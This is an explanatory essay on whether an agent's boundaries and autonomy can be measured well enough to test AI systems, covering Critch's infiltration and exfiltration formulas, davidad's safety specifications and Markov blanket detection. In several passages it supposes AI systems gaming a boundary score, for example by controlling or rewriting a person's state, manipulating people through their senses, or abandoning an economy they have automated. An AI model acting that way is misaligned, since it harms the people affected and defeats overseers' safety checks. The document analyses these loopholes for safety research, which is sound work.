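# Can an agent's boundaries and autonomy be measured well enough to test whether an AI respects them?

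## What a score of boundary respect would have to measure

In AI safety research, a boundary is the part of the world that separates an agent's insides from its environment and carries influence in and out. The standard example is a cell membrane, and others include skin, fences, network firewalls and national borders. Since 2022, a small group of researchers has argued that AI systems should respect the boundaries of people and other agents, partly because this rule seems easier to specify exactly than "human values". Testing whether an AI follows the rule requires a score that falls when the AI intrudes on an agent and otherwise stays the same. Several existing measures might work, most of them from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another.

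### The proposal and its authors

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, developed the idea in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. In *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022), he avoids writing that people *prefer* to have their boundaries respected, because he regards boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. An outsider sees a preference only indirectly, through behaviour, but he thinks different observers can often agree on a boundary "just by counting bits" of information shared between the variables on either side. His formal definition, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), is based on an approximate Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. He also suggests there that colonies of quite different living systems will tend to settle on protocols for respecting boundaries, since a norm stated in terms of information and causation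 means the same thing to everybody. He labels this speculation, though he suspects a theorem could be proved along these lines.

Philosophers have not settled whether boundaries are objective in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on boundaries describes deep controversy over whether they reflect the structure of the world or come from our minds and conventions. If boundaries depend partly on convention, two observers who count bits will get the same answer only after they agree where to count, which is easy for a bacterium but much harder for a town.

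David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, saw an engineering use for boundaries. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he proposed that AI systems plan against a model of the world that people can read and check, and that a verifier prove a plan safe, to a high probability, before anyone carries it out. Such a proof needs a written specification of safety, so he put forward what he calls the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. It holds that humans can understand some set of features of the world's future course, each scored at zero or below, and that keeping them all near zero would make an existential catastrophe very unlikely. His main reason for optimism was work on boundaries by Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. The specification would leave out most of ethics. In a later dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024),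 he said he aimed to formalise "injunctions against doing harm, disrespecting autonomy" and, at its most ambitious, against excluding humans from cooperation.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme Dalrymple ran at the British research agency ARIA, gives examples of such a specification. One sets an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have stayed unharmed had the AI done nothing. Somebody has to define the formula's predicate for harm, such as "injured", and one option is to use a boundary score.

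Chris Lakin, who organised workshops on the subject and wrote much of its introductory material, hopes to locate the important boundaries of moral patients (beings whose treatment matters morally) and then somehow protect them. He expects this to deliver much of what "safety" should mean, though not all, and davidad agrees. To protect the boundaries, davidad imagined a "night watchman", an AI whose objective is the score of the worst-off citizen, which counts violations of that citizen's boundaries and any shortfall in basic access to natural resources. Lakin (2023), in *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, presents this plan sympathetically but disagrees with tasking an AI to minimise violations.

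The plan has since lost some momentum. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the revised thesis of the ARIA programme under its new director, redirects funding to tools for mathematical verification and names cybersecurity as the first application. davidad has also become more hopeful about AI in general. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (Vals and davidad, 2026), he considers it unlikely that today's kind of language model, scaled up to superintelligence, would kill everyone. But the measurement problem does not depend on his plan, because any rule against intruding on people needs some way to tell when an AI has broken it.

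### Membranes and viability regimes

Evan Miyazono, who helped run a workshop on the mathematics of boundaries in April 2024, came away thinking that the word "boundary" covered two things. One is a membrane, which separates an agent's body from its environment and need not be made of matter. The other is a viability regime, the range of conditions in which the agent does well, such as enough food, a bearable temperature, and breathable air.

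An AI can harm people without touching their boundaries. A commenter on Lakin's *Protecting agent boundaries* points out that you can starve a person by emptying the local supermarkets, or kill off humanity by blocking out the sun, without touching anybody's boundary. In another example, from the comments on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), an AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. Lakin replies that if the AI had promised support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That may be right, but it relies on promises, which are not boundaries.

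Cancer is the reverse case. A tumour grows inside the skin, so an AI instructed only to prevent crossings has no reason to help treat it and some reason to keep surgeons away. davidad and Lakin accept that a safety specification would need separate clauses for things like clean air and clean water. A membrane score can therefore be perfect while the agent starves, and a viability score can stay high while an AI secretly medicates someone to keep them in excellent health.

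### The quantities, with coins

Nearly all the candidate scores combine a few ideas, and a coin is enough to explain each of them.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads three times in four, the entropy falls to 0.811 bits because the outcome is easier to guess. A two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 bits.

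Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once you know Y. If a clerk records the result of a fair coin toss without error, the coin and the record share 1 bit. If the clerk gets it wrong one time in four, they share 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. Two coins tossed in different rooms share 0 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so it doesn't show which variable influenced the other.

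Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the information X and Y share once Z is known. Suppose two clerks accurately record the same coin toss. Their records share 1 bit, but for someone who has seen the coin, the second record adds nothing to the first, so the conditional mutual information is 0. The coin is a Markov blanket between the records. Knowing a third variable can also increase the shared information. Suppose two coins are tossed separately and a friend reports only whether they match. The coins share no information on their own, but once the report is known, seeing one coin reveals the other, so they share 1 bit.

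Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that a sender can achieve by choosing how often to send each signal. Someone who lays a coin heads or tails on a table for a friend to read has a channel with a capacity of 1 bit. If she always lays it heads, she transmits no information, but the capacity is still 1 bit because she could have laid it tails. If a passer-by tosses the coin before the friend arrives, the capacity is 0 whatever she does.

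An intervention sets a variable by hand to see what changes as a result. The two clerks' records agree perfectly because both clerks look at the same coin, but someone who only watched the records couldn't tell whether one clerk was copying the other. Interventions can show the difference. If we replace the first record with its opposite, the second stays the same. If we turn the coin over before either clerk looks, both records change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causation on this contrast between watching and setting. It matters here because "the AI did this to her" is a causal claim.

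### An agent with one bit

The running example is a minimal agent whose entire inner state is one bit, 0 or 1, set at the start by a fair coin toss. Time passes in steps. Any attack comes from outside, bypasses the agent's senses, and does not depend on the bit's value or on what happened in earlier steps.

| Version | What happens in each step | The bit at the end of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | An attack flips the bit with probability 0.1 | Usually the old bit, sometimes its opposite |
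| Self-guarded | Attacks arrive and the agent repels them | The old bit |
| Restored | An attack flips the bit with probability 0.1, then an AI that holds a copy of the original writes it back | The original bit |
| Watched | The agent keeps its own bit, while an AI copies it and never writes | The old bit |
| Persuaded | An AI sends a fresh random bit through the agent's senses and the agent adopts it | The AI's latest random bit |

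Someone who sees only the bit at the end of each step cannot tell the self-guarded, restored and watched agents apart. In all three, a coin toss sets the bit, which then stays the same. Yet most people would say that the self-guarded agent is independent, the restored agent is under the AI's control, and the watched agent has kept its independence but lost its privacy.

The persuaded agent poses a different problem. The AI's message came in through the agent's normal input, so it didn't break through the boundary, but the agent's inner state is now whatever the AI last sent. Critch calls letting somebody else change your preferences "a profound kind of vulnerability" and classes it as opening a boundary. He does not think it is always bad, because people cooperate partly by drifting towards the preferences of those around them. The example leaves out viability regimes, because a one-bit agent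 has no conditions it must maintain to survive.

### Six requirements

A usable score needs a way to find the agent, or at least to check a proposed answer. The agent is given in the one-bit example, but not in a hospital ward or a company. A commenter on the dialogue between Lakin and davidad lists cases where somebody will have to choose the boundaries: property rights, the sovereignty of towns, and the point at which a fetus or baby gets a boundary of its own. If the AI being tested chooses them, it can draw them to exclude whatever it affects.

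The score must also be computable from data that somebody could collect. Critch's formal variables in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* describe everything in the world without simplification, so they do not meet this standard, and he does not claim they do. Even a much smaller set of variables is hard to cover, because thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion joint states and any record of them will miss nearly all of those. A working score will therefore depend on a simplified description of the agent and its surroundings, and two analysts who simplify differently may get different scores.

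The score would also have to fall when an AI intrudes, but it is less clear what counts as intrusion. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, considers a membrane pierced when information gets in around it. He is less sure about information that gets out, which he connects with privacy and mind-reading. Small crossings also happen all the time. The same commenter asks whether the carbon dioxide in his breath violates the person next to him, and if not, how much ethanol would. A score in bits would help by distinguishing degrees of intrusion, but bits measure the amount of information, not its importance. For example, changing a "no" to a "yes" on a consent form for surgery takes one bit.

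A score of boundary respect should not fall when an agent invites someone across its boundary. davidad's example is surgery, where a patient agrees to let a surgeon cut into her to remove a tumour and an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation. Critch gives a milder case. An electrician may enter your house and alter it to make the repairs you asked for, but if he rigs your thermostat to send messages from your email account, he has gone beyond the job, even though he has touched only electrical equipment. The score therefore has to account for the scope of the invitation. Critch hopes for general "boundary protocols" to govern such invitations. davidad thinks they would be strictly better than his own version if they worked, but does not see how to fill in the mathematics. Lakin adds that consent does not always cancel a violation. For the persuaded agent, the score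 should depend on whether it asked for the message, which cannot be determined from the bit alone.

The score should identify who supplies the protection. Lakin describes membranes as maintaining themselves against disturbance. Lakin's *What is autonomy?* (2024) defines autonomy as not having your insides controlled by your outsides, while granting that nobody has it completely. On that definition, the restored agent has little autonomy even if its bit stays steady, because the AI could later write back something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy as a barrier to unchecked paternalism, and a score that rates the self-guarded and restored agents equally does not provide that barrier.

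Probably the hardest requirement is that the score still measure boundary respect when an AI optimises it. A capable system told to keep the one-bit agent's state steady could succeed by writing the bit back at every step. davidad (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems*, works through a version of this problem. If an AI maximises the probability of a good outcome, more power will nearly always raise that probability a little, so he would cap the score at something like 98%. The easiest plan might still involve a lot of needless control, so he would also penalise departures from how the world would have gone without powerful AI. But that penalty gives the AI a reason to control people and things to keep them on their expected course. His remedy is to leave the AI's model deeply uncertain about what humans will do, so that the best way to limit the penalty is to leave them alone. A commenter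 asked how that would work when anything useful the AI does has side effects on people's lives, and the exchange did not settle the question.

Patching the loopholes one at a time is unlikely to be enough. A reader of davidad's 2022 plan observed that any system able to find such a policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". *a necessary membrane formalism feature* illustrates this with Steve, an ordinary man who shares his surroundings with a clever AI. Closing every security hole that humans can find does not protect him from a mind that can find more. By 2026, in his conversation with Vals, davidad was calling the optimisation of single-dimensional measures of world-states "the root of all evil", and a boundary score given to an AI as its objective would be such a measure. A score used only by an outside auditor faces less of this pressure, at least until developers start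 using it to choose between systems.

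## Leakage: influence that bypasses an agent's senses

One way to score how well an AI respects an agent's boundaries is to count the bits of information that enter the agent without passing through its senses, or leave it without passing through its actions. Critch gave formulas for both in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, as part of a definition of a living system, and davidad credits Critch with the mathematics behind his own plans.

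### Critch's definition of a living system

A living system, for Critch, meets four conditions:

- (a) It is a part of the world.
- (b) It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior, which he calls the viscera, from everything else, so that cause and effect pass mostly through the boundary.
- (c) The boundary divides into active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry it inward.
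- (d) The boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep all four conditions true.

The last condition is deliberately self-referential. A system survives, in this sense, as long as it makes decisions that preserve it as a decision-maker.

To make this exact, Critch treats the world as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present state. At each time step the world splits into four parts, with nothing left out and nothing counted twice. For a person, they are roughly these:

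| Part | For a person |
|---|---|
| V, the viscera | Brain and inner organs |
| A, the active boundary | Muscles and voice |
| P, the passive boundary | Eyes, ears and the skin's sense of touch |
| E, the environment | Everything else |

A perfect boundary rules out four kinds of direct influence. The environment does not act directly on the viscera (nobody reaches into your brain) or on the active boundary (nobody else moves your arm). The viscera do not act directly on the environment or set what the senses receive.

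Garrabrant doubted that a boundary divides cleanly into actions and perceptions, since some of its features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. For now, we will assume that somebody has already found the four parts in the data.

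### Infiltration and exfiltration

Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how much. With a prime marking the next time step, his two quantities are:

Infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Suppose you know an agent's present insides, actions and perceptions, and you want to predict its insides and actions one step later. Infiltration is the number of bits you gain by also learning the present state of the environment. If everything that reaches the agent comes through its senses, infiltration is zero. Exfiltration measures influence in the other direction. It is the number of bits that the agent's present insides add to a prediction of its environment and perceptions one step later, when you already know its present actions and perceptions and the state of the environment. Critch combines the values for all the time steps into one number, but leaves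 open whether to take the average, an average that discounts later steps, or the maximum. If perceptions counted as part of the environment, infiltration would become non-closure, a measure of individuality that treats ordinary perception as openness too.

Infiltration can also be understood in terms of decisions. Critch defines a decision rule as any function that takes V, A and P and returns probabilities for V′ and A′. The true laws of the world also take E as an input. If some decision rule describes the agent perfectly, then E makes no difference to V′ and A′ once V, A and P are known, and infiltration is zero.

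Critch defines a description error for imperfect rules. One measure he suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise, in bits, from predicting with the wrong probabilities. With that choice, the smallest error any rule can achieve equals the infiltration. Infiltration therefore measures, in bits, the unavoidable error in describing the agent as if its decisions depended only on itself and what it perceives. Critch warns that a low error does not mean the agent decides well. For example, a gambler who reliably backs the wrong horse has no description error, because his choices follow a rule perfectly.

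### Scores for the one-bit agent

For the one-bit agent, V is the bit. These are the scores when each time step runs from the start of one round to the start of the next:

| Version | Infiltration per step | Exfiltration per step |
|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 0.469 bits | 0 |
| Self-guarded | 0 | 0 |
| Restored | 0 | 0 |
| Watched | 0 | 1 bit when the AI first copies the bit, then 0 |
| Persuaded | 0 | 0 |

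The unguarded score assumes that any coming attack is already in the environment when the step begins. Someone who knows only the present bit is then uncertain about the next one by −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits, while someone who also knows the environment has no uncertainty. The decision rule gives the same figure. The best rule gives a 90% probability that the bit will stay the same, so its surprise is 0.152 bits on a step without an attack and 3.322 bits when an attack changes the bit, which averages 0.469 bits.

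Measuring infiltration therefore identifies the agent under attack, as intended. It does not distinguish the self-guarded agent from the restored one, whose bit is whatever the AI writes, or from the persuaded one, whose bit is whatever the AI last sent.

The restored agent passes because of a known weakness in conditional mutual information. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) describes two series that copy each other, so that each one's present state becomes the other's next state. The score is zero despite this influence, because each series' own past is enough to predict its present. Likewise, the restored agent's bit and the AI's copy agree at the start of every step, so someone who knows the bit learns nothing from the copy. But the copy determines the agent's next bit, so changing the copy by hand would change that bit.

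Janzing and colleagues propose that when an effect has a single cause, the strength of the influence should equal the mutual information between the two. By this measure, an AI that writes the bit at every step has 1 bit of influence, while its infiltration score is 0. They also consider it natural for causal strength to be at least as large as the mutual information conditional on the effect's other direct causes, though they don't require this of every reasonable measure. On their view, a positive infiltration score is good evidence of influence, provided the analyst has left out no common cause, but a score of zero is only weak evidence of no influence.

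A perfectly regular attack also scores zero. If the attacker flips the unguarded agent's bit half the time, infiltration is 1 bit per step, the maximum. If the attacker flips it every time, infiltration falls to 0, because the next bit is always the opposite of the present one and can be predicted without looking at the environment. Most people would say the second agent has less control over itself than the first.

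*Information Flows?* (2015) examines transfer entropy, a related quantity, and warns against reading too much into positive values. In one of its examples, the score is a full bit even though the supposed source alone does not help predict the target. The unguarded agent has the same structure, since knowing that an attack is coming does not help predict the next bit unless you also know the present one. The 0.469 bits do show that attacks affect the agent, but they do not measure an amount of content passing from the attacker into the agent. The paper also covers influence through a third variable, which looks direct when the analyst leaves that variable out. An auditor who omits one of the agent's senses from P will therefore count ordinary perception as infiltration.

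The length of the time step matters as well. Critch notes that one could add a parameter for it but doesn't think it crucial. For the one-bit agent, it changes the results:

- If we cut each of the restored agent's steps in two, with the attack in the first half and the repair in the second, infiltration is 0.469 bits in each half.
- The persuaded agent scores 0 only if the AI's message has reached its senses when the step begins. If the AI sends the message and the agent adopts it within one step, the message starts out in E, and infiltration is 1 bit.
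- An attacker who decides at random after the step has begun adds nothing to the score, because the environment at the start of the step does not yet contain the decision.

davidad sees a related problem. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* he calls the single global clock "clearly inadequate" and says he would rather order events by which could have caused which. He understands Garrabrant to want a definition that does not rely on time at all, and expects that to be harder still to work out.

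### Violation as infiltration

Critch presents infiltration as part of a description of living things. Lakin (2023), in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, uses it as a moral test, writing that "Boundary violations are infiltration across human Markov blankets." He accepts that everybody's boundary leaks a little, but argues that people work to reduce the leaks. They want to take in information and then decide what to do with it, much as a bacterium admits things through its gates and ion channels but resists having its membrane pierced. A later post, *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024), takes low infiltration to indicate that nothing has pierced the membrane.

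Lakin gives viruses as one example of leakage because they affect him in ways he can't control or prevent. davidad expected a specification built on boundaries to keep people from dying in pandemics. But a participant in the comments under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* points out that viruses generally enter a cell because the cell lets them in, not by breaking through its membrane. The cell lets nutrients in too, and the participant cannot say how the two cases differ without mentioning preferences.

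The formula doesn't distinguish the virus from the nutrient. If P includes the receptors on the cell's surface, both arrive through P and neither counts as infiltration, but if P excludes the receptors, both count. The same choice arises for a whole person, where P may or may not include the lining of the nose. Food and infection differ in what happens to the cell afterwards, which concerns its viability regime.

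Lakin leaves exfiltration, which includes mind-reading, out of his definition of a violation. He writes that it would be nice to prevent, but it isn't clear to him that anybody except the person concerned could do so. Averaging over time can also understate exfiltration. The AI learns the watched agent's entire inner state in one step, for a score of 1 bit, and learns nothing new after that because the state never changes. Over a hundred steps the average score is 0.01 bits, while the maximum is still 1 bit. An auditor who cares about privacy should probably use the maximum.

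Even the maximum does not detect a party that already knows everything. The restored agent's exfiltration is 0 because the AI has held a copy of the bit from the beginning. In his dialogue with davidad, Lakin suggests that if you had a detailed scan of someone's brain and could simulate it, that person would no longer be sovereign from your perspective and the idea of a boundary would no longer apply. Exfiltration also does not rise when someone infers your thoughts from records of your past behaviour, because the records are already part of the environment. Yet Lakin says a person who feared being predicted this well would probably take evasive action.

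Infiltration also doesn't measure whether the agent survives. *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* (2024) separates actions that cross a boundary from actions that destroy it, and argues that preventing destruction matters more. For example, injecting someone with harmless saline against their will is a violation, while injecting them with a deadly poison is a dissolution. The poisoning may add only a few steps of infiltration, because the agent soon has no boundary left to score, whereas daily saline injections keep the average up for years. A commenter adds that frequent enough violations can amount to dissolution, as when thieves steal from a house so regularly that the owner can't accumulate any property.

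### Invited crossings

Surgery with consent is the standard test of whether a score can tell a welcome crossing from an unwelcome one, and infiltration does surprisingly well on it. Suppose the one-bit agent has a sign, included in A, that it sets to "flip" or "leave" by tossing a fair coin. A surgeon who always follows the sign causes no infiltration, because anyone who knows the bit and the sign can predict the next bit. A surgeon who ignores the sign, and decides beforehand to flip the bit half the time, causes 1 bit per step. One who follows the sign but adds an uninvited flip one time in ten causes 0.469 bits per step. The score therefore reflects both the agent's request and any departure from it.

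This works because the agent's request determines everything the surgeon is supposed to do. A real patient agrees to the removal of a tumour, but the surgeon makes hundreds of small decisions, such as the angle of each cut, using training and judgement the patient lacks. Each of these decisions adds infiltration even though the patient wanted the surgeon to make them, whereas an assailant with a fixed routine, like the attacker who flips the bit every time, adds none.

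Critch's own account of invited crossings relies on decision rules. In his example, Alex and Bailey are two paramecia, a type of single-celled organism. Alex's decision rule leads it to open its boundary to exchange DNA. If Alex does this while leaving Bailey's decision rule operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, the exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it.

Critch does not turn this into a score. One could try scoring only the decision to open, ignoring what comes through afterwards. An auditor would write down Bailey's decision rule before the meeting and check whether the rule, given what Bailey perceived, predicts that Bailey opens. This seems feasible for a paramecium. But the auditor would also need to know what the opening was for, since a cell's opening to DNA does not count as consent to a toxin.

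It is also unclear what it means for the rule to keep operating, because new DNA may change how Bailey behaves from then on. If the auditor insists on the old rule, an ordinary, welcome exchange counts as a violation. If any new rule will do, the auditor must accept almost any change that leaves Bailey following some rule. The same difficulty arises with people, who may freely choose to take advice, fall in love or go to university, and may make decisions quite differently afterwards.

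A commenter on *Boundary violations vs boundary dissolution* asks about convincing someone to accept a vaccine. Another commenter describes a membrane as a filter that the agent maintains and adjusts, and observes that a manipulated agent may adjust it to let harmful things in. An auditor who checks only whether Bailey decided to open would pass such a case.

### Manipulation through the senses

A commenter under Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* argues that closing the side channels does little for an agent's safety. The commenter writes that it "doesn't help very much" to know that an attacker can hijack you only through your attack surface, the computer security term for the set of places where a system accepts input. Lakin agreed and hoped that his later proposal about membranes would address this problem.

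The commenter's worry extends beyond persuasive messages. An agent that tries to understand its surroundings builds a model of them, and if the surroundings contain something dangerous enough, the model may contain it too. The agent has then assembled the attack itself from clues, without anyone sending it in recognisable form. Lakin replied that only the defender can reliably take responsibility for preventing this. The commenter answered that people do not understand their own minds well enough to rule out such weaknesses. If a superintelligence controlled their surroundings and did not filter its output for their safety, the commenter argued, the only responsible course might be to go completely blind for a very long time.

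Infiltration cannot capture any of this because it treats perceptions as given. "Adopt whatever the senses deliver" is a valid decision rule, and it describes the persuaded agent without error. Influence that reaches the agent through the senses therefore adds nothing to infiltration, whatever its source. Critch's informal account is stricter than his formula. In his discussion of corrigibility (whether an AI accepts correction from humans), he writes that an AI would violate a person's boundary by "messing with the human's perceptions" in a way that made her less able to decide for herself.

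davidad's version of the test allows less. In a reply under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, he compares two simplified models of a person, one that respects the boundary and one that uses the same variables but allows influences to cross it. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model predict worse, relative to the second, than it would have done without that action. The first model describes a typical human under ordinary conditions, so it can fail even when everything arrives through the senses. Ordinary speech does not pierce the boundary, but a sound that damages the listener does, and so do some extreme stimuli outside the range the model covers.

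This catches cases that infiltration may miss. If someone encloses your house in concrete while you are inside, davidad thinks that is probably a violation, because the model of a typical person predicts that you can walk out into the street. But if you were already a prisoner, more concrete would not count as a violation, because it would not increase the model's error. The baseline is how people usually live and what would have happened anyway, so a person whose situation is already bad gets less protection.

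Advertising is harder. davidad's answer is "maybe". An advert that works through ordinary human interaction does not pierce the boundary, although he thinks that existing advertising is already pretty bad, and one that acts as an unprecedented stimulus does. He calls this a weak point of the whole concept and wants separate criteria for psychological harm, including persuasion far beyond human skill. (How far AI messages can move people is something researchers have since begun to measure.)

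He offers two possibilities. The first is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans. Supervising AIs of about human level would reject any proposed action they could interpret as a meaningful message. The second is a criterion for deception that treats a person's mental states as beliefs about the world, which he admits is not entirely accurate as science. A commenter replied that the first was probably not an option, because countries were already using such systems against each other in economic warfare and advertisers had a direct incentive to violate people's boundaries.

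## Finding the boundary in data

To calculate infiltration, we first have to sort the world into Critch's viscera, active boundary, passive boundary and environment. We did this by hand for the one-bit agent. But a recording of a hospital ward might contain thousands of unlabelled columns of numbers, and an auditor would have to work out which belong to the patient, which to the ventilator and which to the nurse. Researchers have tried several ways to automate this, but they disagree about how far the answer can be determined from the data.

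### Agents that move

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, published an argument against the simplest approach and credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is usually defined as a set of nodes in a graph whose arrows stand for direct influence. Suppose each node is a place at a particular time. An analyst can draw a blanket around a rock, or around a train that keeps to its timetable, because the analyst knows in advance which places it will occupy. But the path of an animal that turns towards food depends on where the food is, so no fixed set of nodes contains all of the animal and nothing else.

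Waiting to see which way the animal goes doesn't help, because a blanket is a fact about the probabilities before anyone knows the values. Once every value is known, all the nodes are trivially independent of each other and any set of them is a blanket. An analyst who instead builds a graph with a node for "the animal at noon", wherever it happens to be, must already have found the animal and so doesn't need the blanket to find it.

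The one-bit agent shows how large the error can be. Suppose it lives in one of two cells. At each step, a fair coin toss sets a lamp that signals whether the agent should stay or switch cells, and when it switches, it takes its bit along. The environment then puts a fresh random bit in whichever cell the agent isn't using. (As before, we assume the environment already contains the fresh bit when the step begins.) Nobody attacks the agent and its bit never changes, but an analyst who treats cell 1 as the inside and the lamp as the senses will measure 0.906 bits of infiltration per step. When the lamp signals "stay", cell 1 has the same content at the next step three times in four, which leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. When it signals "switch", the next content is a coin toss, or 1 bit, and the two cases average 0.906. Treating both cells as the inside raises the score to 1.5 bits, because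 the inside now includes a cell that the environment keeps refilling.

The analyst needs the variable "the bit in whichever cell the agent occupies", which has an infiltration of 0. The researcher John Wentworth replied to Demski along these lines, arguing that a blanket need not be a set of nodes in the original graph. It can be any variable, including one calculated from many others, as long as the inside and outside are independent once you know it. For example, a person's skin temperature makes sense wherever the person goes, although the formula for it in terms of atoms would be extremely complicated.

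Wentworth then objected to his own reply. If you know which function of the variables forms the blanket, you seem to know already where the agent is, so the simplest version of the theory is still missing something about the agent's location. Demski disagreed, because you can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He accepted that his original argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must fit neatly into a causal model.

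Dropping that assumption loses the direction of influence. In a causal graph, the arrows show which side influences the other, but a variable calculated from billions of atoms has no arrows of its own. It can therefore separate the inside from the outside without showing what goes in and what comes out. Demski guessed that this direction was the main thing Wentworth's reply gave up, and both of Critch's measures depend on it. One commenter suggested building a coarser causal model on top of the atoms, where every change to the model corresponds to some change in the atoms. This would restore the arrows, but somebody would still have to find the model.

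### Boundaries in the model and in the world

Even a blanket that follows the agent may exist only in the analyst's model. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that researchers use the term "Markov blanket" for two things. A "Pearl blanket" is a statistical tool, introduced by Judea Pearl, for identifying which variables a modeller can ignore. A "Friston blanket", named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, is supposed to be a real boundary, such as a cell membrane. Friston's free energy principle holds that anything that maintains itself behaves as if it were minimising its surprise at what it senses, and in many papers on the principle, researchers use blankets to define where an organism or a mind ends.

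One of Bruineberg and colleagues' main examples is Friston's 2013 simulation of a primordial soup, in which particles influence each other at short range and settle into a blob. Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside, and calculated their Markov blanket. In a picture of the result, the blanket looks like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because particles that influence only their neighbours will have their neighbours as a blanket. They add that Friston gave no reason for counting electrochemical forces and ignoring Newtonian ones, and that he had to choose an inside before he could calculate the blanket.

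They also describe a doctor testing a patient's knee-jerk reflex. The spinal neurons that make the leg kick respond both to the doctor's hammer and to commands from the patient's brain. A node's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. If we take the brain's command as the inside, the spinal neurons are its effect and the hammer is another cause of that effect, so the hammer is part of the patient's blanket. Taking the spinal neurons as the inside doesn't solve the problem, because other possible causes of the leg's movement, such as someone else kicking it, would then be in the blanket. An auditor who used the blanket containing the hammer as the boundary would treat the hammer as part of the patient and would not count its blows as infiltration.

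The answer also depends on how finely the model divides things up. The last cause before a sensation could be an object, the light at the retina, or the ions at a single nerve cell. *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft without experiments, proposes choosing the scale with the most effective information and then drawing boundaries where little information passes. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that we can't simply detect a Friston blanket objectively, because its location depends partly on the modeller's choices. The published commentary *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that this conclusion doesn't go far enough, and that Friston blankets don't achieve what their proponents want even if we accept them as a theoretical construct.

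This criticism is probably less serious for a boundary score than for a theory of life. Property lines are conventions too, but once people agree on them, whether somebody trespassed is a question of fact.

### Labels that change over time

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) work in Friston's tradition but accept part of the criticism. They point out that every element of a system has a blanket at every moment, so having a blanket can't be what makes something an object. To choose among the blankets, they look for the one that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves. They don't claim that the resulting objects are metaphysically significant. A good label helps with prediction, much as knowing that something is a proton tells you its charge and mass.

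Their algorithm gives each element, such as a ball or a point on a fuse, a label at each moment: inside, boundary or outside. An element can't go straight from inside to outside without first becoming boundary. The algorithm also has three sets of summary variables, z for the inside, b for the boundary and s for the outside, which change together from one step to the next:

(s′, b′, z′) = M(s, b, z) + constant + noise

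The matrix M has zeros wherever s and z would act directly on each other, so any influence between inside and outside must go through b. Each element's measurements depend only on the summary variables that match its current label. The inside is in effect a derived variable of the kind Wentworth described, because its label can move with the object.

Finding the best labels is hard. Detecting Markov blankets is NP-hard even when they stay still, so no known method is fast in every case. The number of possible labellings also grows exponentially with the number of elements. Five balls with three possible labels each can be labelled in 243 ways at one moment and in about 7 × 10²³ ways over ten moments, before we rule out the forbidden jumps.

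Beck and Ramstead therefore use variational inference, which looks for the best approximation within a simpler family of answers. The algorithm estimates the labels from the summary variables, re-estimates the summary variables from the labels, updates the parameters, and repeats until the answer stops changing. A single score rewards a good fit to the data and penalises complexity. Because the procedure can get stuck on a poor answer, they ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the run with the highest score.

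Beck and Ramstead tried the new algorithm on four simulated systems. The first was Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which five hanging balls knock against each other. An earlier method with fixed labels found a single object centred on the middle ball, no matter how the balls moved. The new algorithm most often labelled the swinging balls as the inside, whichever side they were on, and the stationary balls as the outside. With this labelling, the boundary appears only briefly, during collisions. The next most common labelling treated the stationary balls as the boundary, the balls swinging on one side as the inside, and those on the other side as the outside. They note that people see the toy in both ways too. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm as a way to describe physics, but two auditors who started from these two labellings would protect different things.

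The burning fuse tested whether the labels could follow an object whose material keeps changing. Critics had often cited flames as something blankets could not describe. After training on 200 simulated flames, the best run labelled the flame as the inside, the front and back of the burning zone as the boundary, and the rest of the fuse as the outside. When one flame went out, the object disappeared from the labels. Some lower-scoring runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object instead. Oddly, the summary variable for the inside mostly tracked the heat released, and the one for the outside tracked the flame's position better.

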